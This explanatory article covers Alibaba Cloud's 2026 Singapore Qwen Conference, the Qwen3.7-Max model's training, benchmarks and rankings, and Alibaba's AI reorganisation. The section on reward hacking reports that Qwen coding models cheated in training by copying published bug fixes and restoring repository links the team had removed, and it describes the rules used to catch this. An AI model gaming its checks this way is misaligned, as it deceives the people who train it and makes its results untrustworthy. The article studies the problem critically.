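# Alibaba Cloud's First International Qwen Conference: The AI Agent Products and Training Programme Launched in Singapore

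## The conference and what was announced

On 26 May 2026 Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, held its first international Qwen Conference at the Sands Expo and Convention Centre in Singapore. Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models. At the conference, the company offered customers outside China a new language model, Qwen3.7-Max, a platform for renting models, and a set of products for building and running AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps and operate other software. Alibaba Cloud also launched a programme with a union association and a data centre operator to train more than 1,000 small businesses and students in Singapore.

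Alibaba Cloud announced the launches on 26 May 2026. They are easy to misdate to June, when the first trainees could register and Alibaba Cloud began offering its tools to up to 200 union members. Some trade coverage also appeared late, including Back End News' *Alibaba Cloud boosts AI ecosystem with agent services* (2026), published on 7 June. Xinhua's *Alibaba Cloud partners with Singapore trade union, data center provider* (2026) is dated 26 May and puts the start of the training in June.

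Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power, storage, databases and AI models over the internet, as Amazon Web Services does. It is China's top cloud provider, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). Qwen dates from 2023, and the PyTorch Foundation, an open-source software body, counts it among the most widely adopted families of open-weight models, meaning models whose learned numbers anyone can download and run. But Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen3.7-Max closed, so customers can use that model only through Alibaba's own service or a partner's, and where that service is available matters a good deal to customers abroad.

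Singapore is the headquarters of Alibaba Cloud's international business, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.7 Max at inaugural Singapore conference*, and the company already sold cloud services from a Singapore region. This is probably why it held the conference there.

### How an agent works

A chatbot answers a question, whereas an agent works in a loop. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent that the site is slow and asks it to fix the problem. The model first writes a short plan to check the server and then the database. Next it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a command or program, in this case one that reads the server's processor load. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software around it executes the request and appends the result, say 96 per cent, to the text so far. The model receives the longer text and requests a second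 server. The software starts one and appends a confirmation. The model then requests a measurement of the page's loading time and receives a good figure. It writes a report to the owner instead of another tool call, and the loop ends because the software has nothing left to execute.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that caused a frenzy in China in early 2026, is a harness, and so is Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic. A harness can often work with models from several companies, so a company that sells models has good reason to fit them to the harnesses people already use. Alibaba (2026) says it optimised Qwen3.7-Max for harnesses including OpenClaw, Claude Code, Hermes Agent, Qwen Paw and its own coding tool, Qoder.

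Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and cloud companies commonly bill by the token. Agents use many tokens because the model processes all the accumulated text again at every step. If a task starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000, the tenth step takes in 14,000 tokens, and all ten steps take in 95,000. In *What's driving Alibaba's push into AI agents* (Inside Retail Asia, 2026), the China tech analyst Poe Zhao estimates that agents consume "tens to hundreds more tokens per day" than a typical chat session, which presumably means tens to hundreds of times more.

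The text can grow only until it fills the model's context window, which is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Computer Weekly reported that Qwen3.7-Max has a context window of one million tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, the shop owner's agent would fill that window after almost a thousand steps, and the harness would then have to shorten or drop older text.

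### From Hangzhou to Singapore

Alibaba Cloud had already shown much of this in China. At its summit in Hangzhou on 20 May, it presented Qwen3.7-Max, a new AI chip called the Zhenwu M890, and a server that joins 128 AI processors. Caixin's *Alibaba Expands AI Push With Model Update, New Chip* (2026) covers the same launches.

Two of the platforms shown in Singapore were first presented in Hangzhou, according to Huanqiu's *阿里云面向Agentic时代全面升级,发布全新“芯-云-模型-推理”技术体系*. One was 千问云, literally "Qwen Cloud", a new website for the company's model services. The other was the Skills portal, through which agents can operate Alibaba's cloud products. The reasoning behind both, Huanqiu explains, is that agents have little use for the menus and dashboards of a console, where people log in to pick products and set parameters. An agent needs a structured description of each function, a clear way to call it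 and a predictable response.

In Hangzhou, Liu Weiguang, a senior vice-president of the cloud unit, made a national pitch: "What we're building is China's AI factory," the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported. In *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era*, the company said Qwen3.7-Max would be available to customers elsewhere "soon". Six days later, Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced that the model was available in the Singapore region of Model Studio, its existing platform for developers, and the company also launched Qwen Cloud for the global market.

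The JVS Agent Suite, the training programme and a hackathon were new at the Singapore conference, although Alibaba Cloud had already released a personal assistant, JVS Claw, on 13 March, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Joins OpenClaw-Driven AI Agent Race With Wukong Platform* (2026).

| Product | Function | Intended user | Status on 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Language model for long agent tasks | Developers and enterprises | Available on Model Studio, Singapore region |
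| Skills portal | Lets agents call functions of more than 60 cloud products | Cloud customers with agents | Live; in China since 20 May |
| Agents for single cloud products | Help to manage databases, big data, operations and security | Cloud administrators | In existence, according to Alibaba Cloud; no release dates |
| Infrastructure upgrades | Isolated environments for running agents, memory across tasks | Cloud customers with agents | In progress |
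| Qwen Cloud | Single point of access to Qwen and other companies' models | Developers, businesses and agents | Live for the global market |
| JVS Claw Teams | Runs an organisation's OpenClaw-based agents in the cloud | Enterprises | Debut |
| JVS Mobile | Agents that carry out tasks across mobile applications | Enterprises | Debut |
| Hackathon | Contest to build agents on Qwen Cloud | Developers and start-ups | Launch |
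| Training programme | Access to AI tools, with workshops | Small businesses and students in Singapore | Launch; first registrations from June |

These items were at different stages. Customers abroad could start using the model, the Skills portal and Qwen Cloud that day. Alibaba Cloud gave no price or general availability date for the two JVS products in its announcement. It was vaguer still about the infrastructure, which it said it was "upgrading", and it did not name any of the agents for single cloud products.

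### Speakers, partners and smaller announcements

Alibaba Cloud's published keynote agenda, which was subject to change, ran from 9:30 to 11:50 a.m. Desmond Tan, a senior minister of state in the Singapore prime minister's office, gave the welcome address. He is also deputy secretary-general of the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the union federation whose technology association is a partner in the training programme. Computer Weekly reported that he used his speech to call for AI with "no jobless growth".

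The main speaker was Feifei Li, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer and president of its international business. Computer Weekly spells his name "Li Fei Fei", but he is not Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist known for the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Li said in Singapore that "a workforce of agents has arrived". The agenda listed him in three sessions: the opening keynote, a conversation about trustworthy agents and a panel on inference, which is the running of a model after its training. Two colleagues had their own sessions, Alex Chen on model services and Junhua Wang on cloud infrastructure for agents.

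Li's conversation was with Tommy Eastman, head of strategy at Nous Research, an American developer of open models. The guests on the inference panel were Marc Hamilton, a vice-president of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Yun Jin, head of infrastructure at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. NVIDIA and Fireworks AI both compete with part of Alibaba's range, since NVIDIA sells AI chips and Fireworks AI sells much the same service as Qwen Cloud. The guests' participation is evidence that Alibaba Cloud has working contacts in the American industry, but it is not an endorsement of the new products.

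The last outside speaker on the agenda was Narek Hayrapetyan of Picsart, a company that makes design and video editing tools. Picsart and Alibaba Cloud launched the Happy Horse Awards that day, a competition for short films made with HappyHorse, Alibaba's video generation model. Under Picsart's rules, entries had to be vertical videos between 15 seconds and five minutes long, carry the contest's watermark, and be posted on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube by 14 June. The grand prize was $5,000. According to Picsart's *Meet the Happy Horse Awards Winner*, a creator named Gilang won with a fantasy film, *The Iron Hooves*.

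Alibaba Cloud also announced that it had joined the PyTorch Foundation as a Platinum member. The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, oversees PyTorch, an open-source framework for building, training and running neural networks. Mitchell (2026) reported the news on 27 May in *Alibaba Cloud joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member*. Platinum membership includes a say in how the foundation is run. Junhua Wang took a seat on the governing board, and Tao Ma, a principal engineer, joined the technical advisory council.

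The PyTorch Foundation reported that the company intends to contribute engineering work and to make PyTorch run equally well on different makes of hardware. Alibaba has an obvious interest in the second aim, because developers write much of their AI software in PyTorch and a new chip that runs it badly will be hard to sell. Other Chinese companies have also joined. In September the Linux Foundation presented Alibaba Cloud in Shanghai alongside the chip designer Cambricon, also a Platinum member, and Ant Group, a Gold member, according to its *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*.

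### The reorganisation behind the launch

Ten weeks before the conference, Alibaba reorganised its AI business around selling tokens. *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (Hall, 2026) reports that chief executive Eddie Wu formed a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, on 16 March and took direct charge of it. Wu gave the group the mission to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens", according to a staff letter quoted in PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy*.

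Its five units follow that scheme, according to *China's Alibaba Sets Up New Token Group to Revamp AI Business* (Chen, 2026). Tongyi Lab, which develops the models, creates tokens. A "model as a service" line, which sells access to models, delivers the tokens. The other three units apply them. Qwen builds the consumer assistant of that name, Wukong builds a workplace platform for companies, and AI Innovation tries out new applications. The group is one of Alibaba's core businesses, alongside e-commerce and cloud services.

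Alibaba had several reasons to act when it did. Demand for OpenClaw agents was driving up the use of computing power, and the company found itself losing ground to start-ups, Caixin reported. Lin Junyang, the head of the Qwen model division, had left in early March, the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year. Competition within China had also pushed prices so low that leading Chinese models cost as little as a tenth or a twentieth as much as American ones, according to Hall. A supplier that earns so little per token has to sell many more of them, and agents use large numbers of tokens.

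The company's own estimate of the market for agents is much larger. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told a Siemens event in Beijing on 23 March that nearly $50 trillion of a $110 trillion world economy is tied to white-collar workers, and that the market for agents could therefore be "bigger than all other industries combined", as Alibaba (2026) reported. By those figures, white-collar work is less than half of the economy, so the market would not be bigger than all other industries combined even if agents could do all of that work.

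Reports in March, including Inside Retail Asia's, described the change as a separation of the AI businesses from the cloud arm. Judging by the Singapore conference, the separation seems to affect management more than sales. The conference carried Alibaba Cloud's name, but the models on offer came from Tongyi, which was by then part of the new group. Alibaba also still expected model services to become its cloud division's largest source of revenue. The agent products overlap too. JVS Claw came from Alibaba Cloud, and four days later Alibaba's DingTalk unit introduced Wukong, which competes to some extent for the same business customers.

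Alibaba made further organisational changes before and after the conference. In a memo of 8 April, Wu turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit under Zhou Jingren and set up a group-wide technology committee, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). One committee member, Feifei Li, had only recently become Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer when he opened the Singapore conference. On 8 June, less than two weeks after the conference, Alibaba announced another unit, Token Foundry, also under Wu. *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (Dou, 2026) reports that it combined Tongyi with a laboratory from the Taobao and Tmall shopping business, which put the Qwen and HappyHorse developers in one organisation.

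## How Qwen3.7-Max was trained and tested by Alibaba

Nearly everything outsiders know about how Qwen3.7-Max was trained comes from one Alibaba Cloud blog post, *Qwen3.7*, published in the week of the Hangzhou summit. In it, the company outlines its training method and reports a 35-hour programming run, an effort to catch cheating during training, a simulated business and many benchmark scores. Alibaba ran all of these tests itself.

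### Tasks, harnesses and verifiers

Qwen3.7-Max learned its agent skills partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make outputs like those in high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many attempts the model gets better at earning high scores, which does not always mean it gets better at the task.

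A model can pick up habits that work only in the harness it practised in. For example, one harness may offer a tool that replaces a passage in a file and expects requests in JSON, a strict data format, while another offers only a command line. A model that has practised in the first may write malformed requests in the second, and so fail to fix a bug it could otherwise have fixed easily.

Alibaba's Qwen team had already run into this problem with an earlier open-weight coding model. Its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on recordings of agents in one harness steadily improved results in that harness but carried over only weakly to others. The team also tested whether models from several companies could follow the tool-call formats of five coding harnesses. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, followed the format every time in one harness and never in another.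 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed it between 14 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the harness. Training on a wider variety of formats, with the same amount of data, improved the Qwen model's results on a standard bug-fixing test.

For Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba Cloud splits every training exercise into three parts. The task is the problem to solve, such as a bug that makes a shop's website apply a discount twice. The harness supplies the tools and instructions. The verifier checks whether the attempt succeeded, perhaps by running hidden tests or by using another language model to mark the repair against a checklist. The training software can recombine these parts freely, so the model practises fixing the same bug with different harnesses and verifiers.

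With 10 tasks, 4 harnesses and 3 verifiers, there are 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 possible exercises. Adding a fifth harness would create 30 more without any new tasks. But the 120 exercises still contain only ten problems, and some combinations would make no sense, since tests written for a bug fix cannot be used to grade a spreadsheet. The variety is meant to keep tricks from being rewarded, because a habit that works in one harness brings no reward in the other three, and an answer that merely satisfies one verifier will often fail another.

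Alibaba also increased the number and variety of its training environments, the sets of files, programs and services in which the tasks take place. As it added environments, the model's average rank across a group of benchmarks rose into the top three, close behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Alibaba Cloud reports that none of those benchmarks' environments had appeared in training. It also found that gains on some of the benchmarks predicted gains on the rest, which it takes as a sign of general improvement. This seems plausible, but average rank is a fairly weak measure because it depends on which rivals are included and counts a narrow win as much as a wide one.

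### Results in different harnesses

Alibaba checked whether the method had worked by running the finished model on two of its own benchmarks in three harnesses: OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes. QwenClawBench imitates requests people make to OpenClaw-style agents, and CoWorkBench consists of long assignments in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* reports scores from the company's charts of 64.3 to 70.7 on QwenClawBench and 66.0 to 68.3 on CoWorkBench.

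Alibaba Cloud describes this performance as strong and consistent across harnesses. That is fair for CoWorkBench, but the 6.4-point spread on QwenClawBench is harder to dismiss, because the company elsewhere counts a 0.6-point lead over Opus 4.6 as a success. To its credit, Alibaba used the lowest QwenClawBench score, 64.3, as its headline result. The company does not list the harnesses it used in training. If these three were among them, the test cannot show how the model would perform in an unfamiliar harness.

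*PawBench* provides a partial check. It runs many models through the same 150 tasks in three harnesses, but it comes from AgentScope, an open-source agent project that Alibaba researchers started, so it is not really independent. Qwen3.7-Max scored 72.3 in Hermes, 72.5 in OpenClaw and 77.6 in QwenPaw, AgentScope's own harness.

| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | QwenPaw | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
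| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 76.9 | 75.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 71.4 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 72.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 68.5 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 10.3 |

Qwen3.7-Max's scores depended on the harness about half as much as Qwen3.6-Max-Preview's, about as much as Qwen3.6-Plus's, and more than twice as much as Opus 4.6's. Some of the 150 tasks involve images, which Qwen3.7-Max cannot process. This may have lowered its scores somewhat, but it would not obviously explain why they varied across harnesses.

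In an academic study of the same idea, *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) split the harness into five components, such as the tools and the way it shortens old text, and made three versions of each, giving 243 possible harnesses. They trained small Qwen models in 18 of these and then tested them in Claude Code, which the models had never used. On general office-type tasks, the smaller model succeeded 33.9 per cent of the time before this training, 39.0 per cent after training in a single harness and 45.4 per cent after training in 18. On harder professional tasks, its success rate fell from 6.8 to 5.8 per cent after training in a single harness but rose to 14.8 per cent after training in 18.

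Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found much smaller gains. They trained a Qwen model with eight billion parameters on recorded attempts from four coding harnesses. Its average success rate in those harnesses rose by less than one percentage point, and in a fifth harness, not used in training, they could not distinguish the change from zero. The choice of harness affected the success rate far more than the training did. Averaged over the versions of the model they compared, the rate was 2.1 per cent in one harness and 9.3 per cent in another.

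The difference may come from the set-up. Bai and colleagues had 13,500 tasks and let the model make fresh attempts as it improved, while Le and colleagues mostly replayed a fixed set of recordings from 183 tasks. Le and colleagues refreshed the recordings once in a separate run, without a clear gain. Alibaba's method seems closer to the first study's, which is mildly encouraging. But both teams worked with small models, and neither measured the size of the effect in Qwen3.7-Max. To do that, Alibaba would have to train a second copy of the model in a single harness and compare the two. It has published no such comparison.

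### The 35-hour kernel run

The best-known claim about Qwen3.7-Max is that it worked on its own for 35 hours to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. A language model runs the same few kernels over and over, so a faster kernel can save a lot of computing time.

The kernel, named Extend Attention, is part of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. It computes attention, the operation in which a model calculates how much each earlier token matters to the token it is processing. Software that runs language models stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and Extend Attention compares newly generated tokens with up to about 32,000 entries in that cache. It spends most of its time fetching stored numbers from memory rather than doing arithmetic, so speeding it up requires a better way of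 reading memory. A faster version should help agents in particular, because they carry long text from step to step.

Alibaba ran the test on a cloud server with ZW-M890 chips from T-Head, its semiconductor arm. This was the Zhenwu M890 that Alibaba had presented in Hangzhou. According to Alibaba Cloud, the model had not encountered this chip in training and received no hardware manual, performance measurements or example kernels. It had a description of the task, SGLang's existing version of the kernel, written in the kernel programming language Triton, and a script to evaluate new versions.

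The model wrote a version of the kernel, compiled it, ran the script, read the result and tried again. In about 35 hours it made 1,158 tool calls and evaluated 432 versions, or roughly one every five minutes. It repaired compilation failures and wrong results, measured where the kernel was losing time, and changed the design several times. It was still finding worthwhile improvements after 30 hours.

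The final kernel ran 10.0 times as fast as SGLang's version, measured as a geometric mean over several workloads. Engineers prefer the geometric mean for speedups because it is less affected by one very large result than the ordinary average is. For example, if a kernel runs 4 times as fast on one workload and 25 times as fast on another, the geometric mean is 10 (the square root of 4 × 25), while the ordinary average is 14.5. The geometric mean still hides variation, so a customer with a workload like the first would see only a fourfold speedup.

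Alibaba gave the same job to four other models:

| Model | Developer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 10.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 1.1 |

These figures partly measure persistence, which the table does not separate from skill at writing kernels. A session ended once a model had gone five rounds without a tool call, and some rivals' sessions ended early under this rule. They might have done better if the harness had prompted them to continue. Still, it is reasonable to reward persistence because it is useful in an agent.

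All four of the other models are Chinese, which matters because Claude Opus 4.6, an American model, did slightly better than Qwen3.7-Max on KernelBench L3, a set of 50 kernel problems that Alibaba ran on NVIDIA chips. Opus 4.6 produced a faster kernel for 98 per cent of the problems and Qwen3.7-Max for 96 per cent, a difference of one problem. The other Chinese models did so for between 48 and 80 per cent, so Qwen3.7-Max seems unusually good at this work.

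Qwen3.7-Max's median speedup on KernelBench was also much smaller, at 1.98 times the speed of PyTorch's standard mode. The two results have different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the tenfold gain was partly due to the starting point. SGLang's kernel may have run badly on a new chip, leaving a lot of room for improvement. Alibaba used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check for cheating on KernelBench, but it mentions no such check for the 35-hour run.

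At the Singapore conference, Ken Xu, a solution architect director at Alibaba Cloud, made a broader claim. He told reporters that the model can run for 35 hours "without any performance degradation", Computer Weekly reported. The kernel run does not support this. It was a single, unusually forgiving task, because a script scored every version within minutes and the model could go back to its best version so far, so a bad hour wasted only that hour. The final speedup would look the same whether the model's judgement stayed good throughout or got worse after the first day. To measure degradation, Alibaba would have to give the model comparable problems early and late in a long session and compare the results.

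Few other jobs come with a script that scores the work every five minutes. An agent that spends 35 hours on a market analysis gets no such feedback, so an early mistake can go unnoticed and spoil everything that follows. The run is good evidence that Qwen3.7-Max can keep improving a program for more than a day when it gets frequent and objective feedback, but it is not much evidence about anything else. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the related objection that the claim rests on an internal test that independent benchmarks had not yet validated.

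The tenfold speedup applied to only one kernel, although TechNode's report that the process had improved "inference speed by roughly 10x" suggests that a whole language model ran ten times as fast. If attention took up 30 per cent of the model's running time, a kernel ten times as fast would cut that to 3 per cent of the original total. Total running time would fall to 73 per cent of what it was, making the model about 1.4 times as fast.

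### Catching reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high score in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task. It is a particular problem in programming exercises based on real bug fixes, because the correct answer is often on the internet. An agent asked to fix an open-source program can find and copy the fix that the program's developers published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The copied fix passes the hidden tests, the training software rewards the attempt, and the model learns to search for answers.

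The Qwen team had seen this problem with its earlier coding model too. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team deleted the links between the practice copies and the original code, but the model learned to restore them or to download the code's history by other means. Agents need the internet to read documentation and install software, so the team kept it available and blocked every tool call that contained both a repository's address and a command for network access. After reading recorded attempts by hand, the team concluded that it had effectively eliminated the behaviour.

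For the newer model, Alibaba had Qwen3.7-Max do part of this policing itself. The model retrieved records of training runs, looked for suspicious patterns and wrote rules to detect them. It tested each rule, searched for counterexamples and revised the rule where necessary. According to The Decoder, which takes its totals from Alibaba's chart, the model checked 13,952 training runs in 86 hours, made 11,196 test calls, added 13 rules and flagged 1,618 cases. The new rules covered tricks such as copying source files from elsewhere, fetching a published fix by its web address, and searching Gerrit, where programmers review one another's changes.

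If each case is a separate run, the rules flagged 11.6 per cent of runs. That is high given that the team had considered the problem solved for the earlier model, although the exercises may have been different. A more capable model probably finds more ways around a fixed rule, and a rule that matches GitHub addresses might well miss a search on Gerrit.

Alibaba Cloud calls the flags accurate but has not published an error rate. The rules could flag a run in which the agent did not cheat, because an agent that downloads a library to read its documentation can look much like one that is stealing the answer. If the training software then withholds the reward, the model learns to avoid a legitimate step. The rules could also miss cheating. They left 12,334 runs unflagged, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those contained a trick that no rule described. Alibaba could estimate both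 error rates by having people read a few hundred flagged and unflagged runs, but it has not published the results of any such check.

Even a few missed cases can matter, because training that penalises only the shortcuts the rules catch still rewards the others, and the model may move towards them. Using a similar model to monitor the training could make this worse, since the two may overlook the same things. The monitor is still a reasonable idea, because people could not have read almost 14,000 long records in 86 hours, and programmers can check 13 rules more easily than a model's unexplained verdicts. But the count of 1,618 covers only what the rules matched and does not measure how much cheating was left.

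### A simulated start-up

Alibaba also tested long-term planning with YC-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a small company for a year. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each model $200,000, eight employees and a market of contracts. The model chooses contracts and assigns employees to them. Completed work builds trust with the client, which reduces the effort needed for that client's later contracts, but it also raises the pay of the employees who did it. About a third of the clients are dishonest, and once the model accepts one of their contracts, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount. The model has to recognise these clients from its own failures. Because the harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation, the model also has to record what it has learned in notes, or it will accept contracts from the same clients again.

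He and colleagues ran 12 models of early 2026 through the simulation three times each, and only five made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, finishing with an average of $1.27 million. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Taking notes was the best predictor of success. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had listed the dishonest clients by about the 25th turn.

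Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.7-Max completed 237 contracts and earned $2.08 million, compared with $1.05 million for Qwen3.6-Plus and $352,000 for Qwen3.5-Plus. The model identified dishonest clients, avoided them afterwards and recovered from a mid-year crisis.

Qwen3.7-Max's $2.08 million and Opus 4.6's $1.27 million may not be the same quantity. Alibaba Cloud reports "total revenue", whereas He and colleagues rank models by the money left at the end, after salaries. At the midpoints of the benchmark's default pay bands, eight employees cost about $47,000 a month before any raises, so salaries take well over half a million dollars out of a year's revenue. But He and colleagues sometimes write "revenue" when they mean final funds, and Alibaba may have done the same. If so, Qwen3.7-Max beat the earlier record comfortably.

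It is also unclear how many times Alibaba ran the simulation. A single run can be misleading, as one of the three Opus 4.6 runs ended with only $750,000. Qwen3.7-Max had also been trained on similar tasks. Alibaba Cloud says it lengthened a family of training tasks called "Dynamic Cumulative Survival Games" to strengthen long-term planning. Training for a skill and then testing it is legitimate, but it makes a high score in a business simulation weaker evidence that the model could manage a real business, where clients negotiate and nobody states the amount of work as a number.

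### The benchmark table

Alibaba's main table compares Qwen3.7-Max with Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting, three Chinese rivals and Qwen3.6-Plus. These are some of the scores for the first two:

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in open-source software | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | Using outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to agents | 76.4 | 75.8 |
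| ClawEval | Tasks for OpenClaw-style agents | 65.2 | 70.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 41.4 | 40 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 97.1 | 96.2 |

Most of these gaps are small. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the difference between 80.4 and 80.8 per cent is two tasks. Qwen3.7-Max scores close to Opus 4.6 overall, higher on several reasoning tests and lower on some long agent tasks.

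Alibaba's choice of comparison makes Qwen3.7-Max look somewhat better than it is. Alibaba published the table after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, and included no models from OpenAI or Google. The table shows only that Qwen3.7-Max had matched Anthropic's previous model, though a reader could easily conclude that it had matched the best American models. Independent testers compared Qwen3.7-Max with a wider range of models and ranked it lower.

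At least four of the tests, QwenWebDev, QwenClawBench, CoWorkBench and QwenWorldBench, come from the Qwen team. A company that writes its own tests can favour its own model without meaning to, because it tends to test what it has worked on. This does not seem to have decided the results, since Opus 4.6 came out ahead on CoWorkBench. Others can repeat QwenClawBench, which is open source, but not CoWorkBench or QwenWorldBench, which are internal.

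Alibaba published its test settings in some detail, and a few affect how comparable its scores are with those published elsewhere. For the SWE-bench tests, the company used an internal harness. It also corrected tasks it considered faulty in SWE-bench Pro, a harder version, and reran all the models on the corrected set. This is fair to the models in the table, but it means that Qwen3.7-Max's 60.6 on SWE-bench Pro is not comparable with scores from the original test. On NL2Repo, in which a model writes a whole software project from a description, Alibaba blocked commands that could have downloaded the finished project, a sensible precaution given what its own models did in training.

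### Model size and the missing technical report

Alibaba Cloud's blog post does not state the size of Qwen3.7-Max. Computer Weekly reported from Singapore that the model has more than one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a language model, but did not attribute the figure to anyone. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the Intelligence Index, lists the size as undisclosed on its *Qwen3.7 Max* page. DeepLearning.AI's article lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The trillion figure may well be right, and someone may have mentioned it at the press briefing, but it is best treated as unconfirmed.

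Even a confirmed parameter count would not by itself show how much computation Qwen3.7-Max needs, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, has 80 billion parameters but uses three billion at a time, so it takes far less computing power to run than its full size suggests. Alibaba has disclosed neither the total nor the number used per token for Qwen3.7-Max.

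Alibaba promised a technical report explaining its training method and the effect of adding environments, but it does not appear to have published one by December 2026. It did publish such a report for Qwen3-Coder-Next, detailed enough for outsiders to learn which harnesses the team used and how the model cheated. But that model has open weights, and Alibaba has less to gain from explaining a closed model like Qwen3.7-Max. Artificial Analysis now marks Qwen3.7-Max as deprecated in favour of Qwen3.8 Max, which probably makes a full account of the older model's training less likely.

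## How Qwen3.7-Max ranked, and the models that replaced it

At the conference, Alibaba Cloud announced that Qwen3.7-Max ranked fifth in the world and first among Chinese models, a claim that appears in its *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*. The ranking came from an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, which makes it more credible than the company's own benchmark table. The claim was correct at the time, although "fifth" depended on the counting method, and Qwen3.7-Max led other Chinese models for less than two months.

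### What the index measured in May 2026

The Intelligence Index combines a model's results on several tests into one number. Version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026, had ten tests in four groups, and each group made up a quarter of the score.

| Group | Tests |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office work that ends in a finished file), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service at a simulated phone company) |
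| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard (jobs at a command line), SciCode (scientific programming) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual recall), AA-LCR (questions about long documents), IFBench (following precise instructions) |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt (physics problems) |

Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranks it "fifth or seventh", depending on how one treats reasoning levels, the settings that control how long a model thinks before it answers. Two copies of the ranking from the following days explain both positions. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists each model once. Among the models that were probably on the list at the time of the conference, Qwen3.7-Max is fifth, behind GPT-5.5 (60.2), Claude Opus 4.7 (57.3), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (57.2) and GPT-5.4 (56.8). lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence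 Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) lists each reasoning level separately, so GPT-5.5 takes three places above Qwen3.7-Max instead of one, and Qwen3.7-Max drops to seventh.

Both copies also include Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 61.4 and had taken first place by 31 May. If each model is counted once, Qwen3.7-Max was therefore sixth within days of the conference.

Counting each model once seems fair, since a customer choosing between suppliers cares little that OpenAI's model beats Alibaba's at three settings. But the exact rank matters little under either count. Only 0.7 points separated Opus 4.7 from Qwen3.7-Max, and a slightly different choice of tests could easily have reordered the four models in that range. The choice of tests is less likely to explain the 3.6-point gap to GPT-5.5.

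The claim about Chinese models had stronger support. The next best Chinese models in MEO Advisors' list were MiniMax M3, with 54.7, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with 53.8.

### Long answers and declined questions

Qwen3.7-Max wrote about 97 million tokens during the tests, compared with an average of 35 million. This does not invalidate the score, since most models now improve their answers by reasoning at length first. But a customer who limits how long the model reasons, to save time or money, may not get the performance the score suggests.

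The model also had the lowest hallucination rate of the frontier models tested on AA-Omniscience, 23 per cent, partly because it often declined to answer. Noqta (2026) reports that it attempted 48.0 per cent of the questions, down from 67.3 per cent previously. The benchmark adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores questions the model declines. Qwen3.7-Max scored 14 out of a possible 100.

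Of every 100 questions, the model answered 48 and declined 52. Correct answers exceeded wrong ones by 14, so about 31 were correct and 17 wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Here that is 17 out of 69, or about 25 per cent, which is close to the published figure given the rounding.

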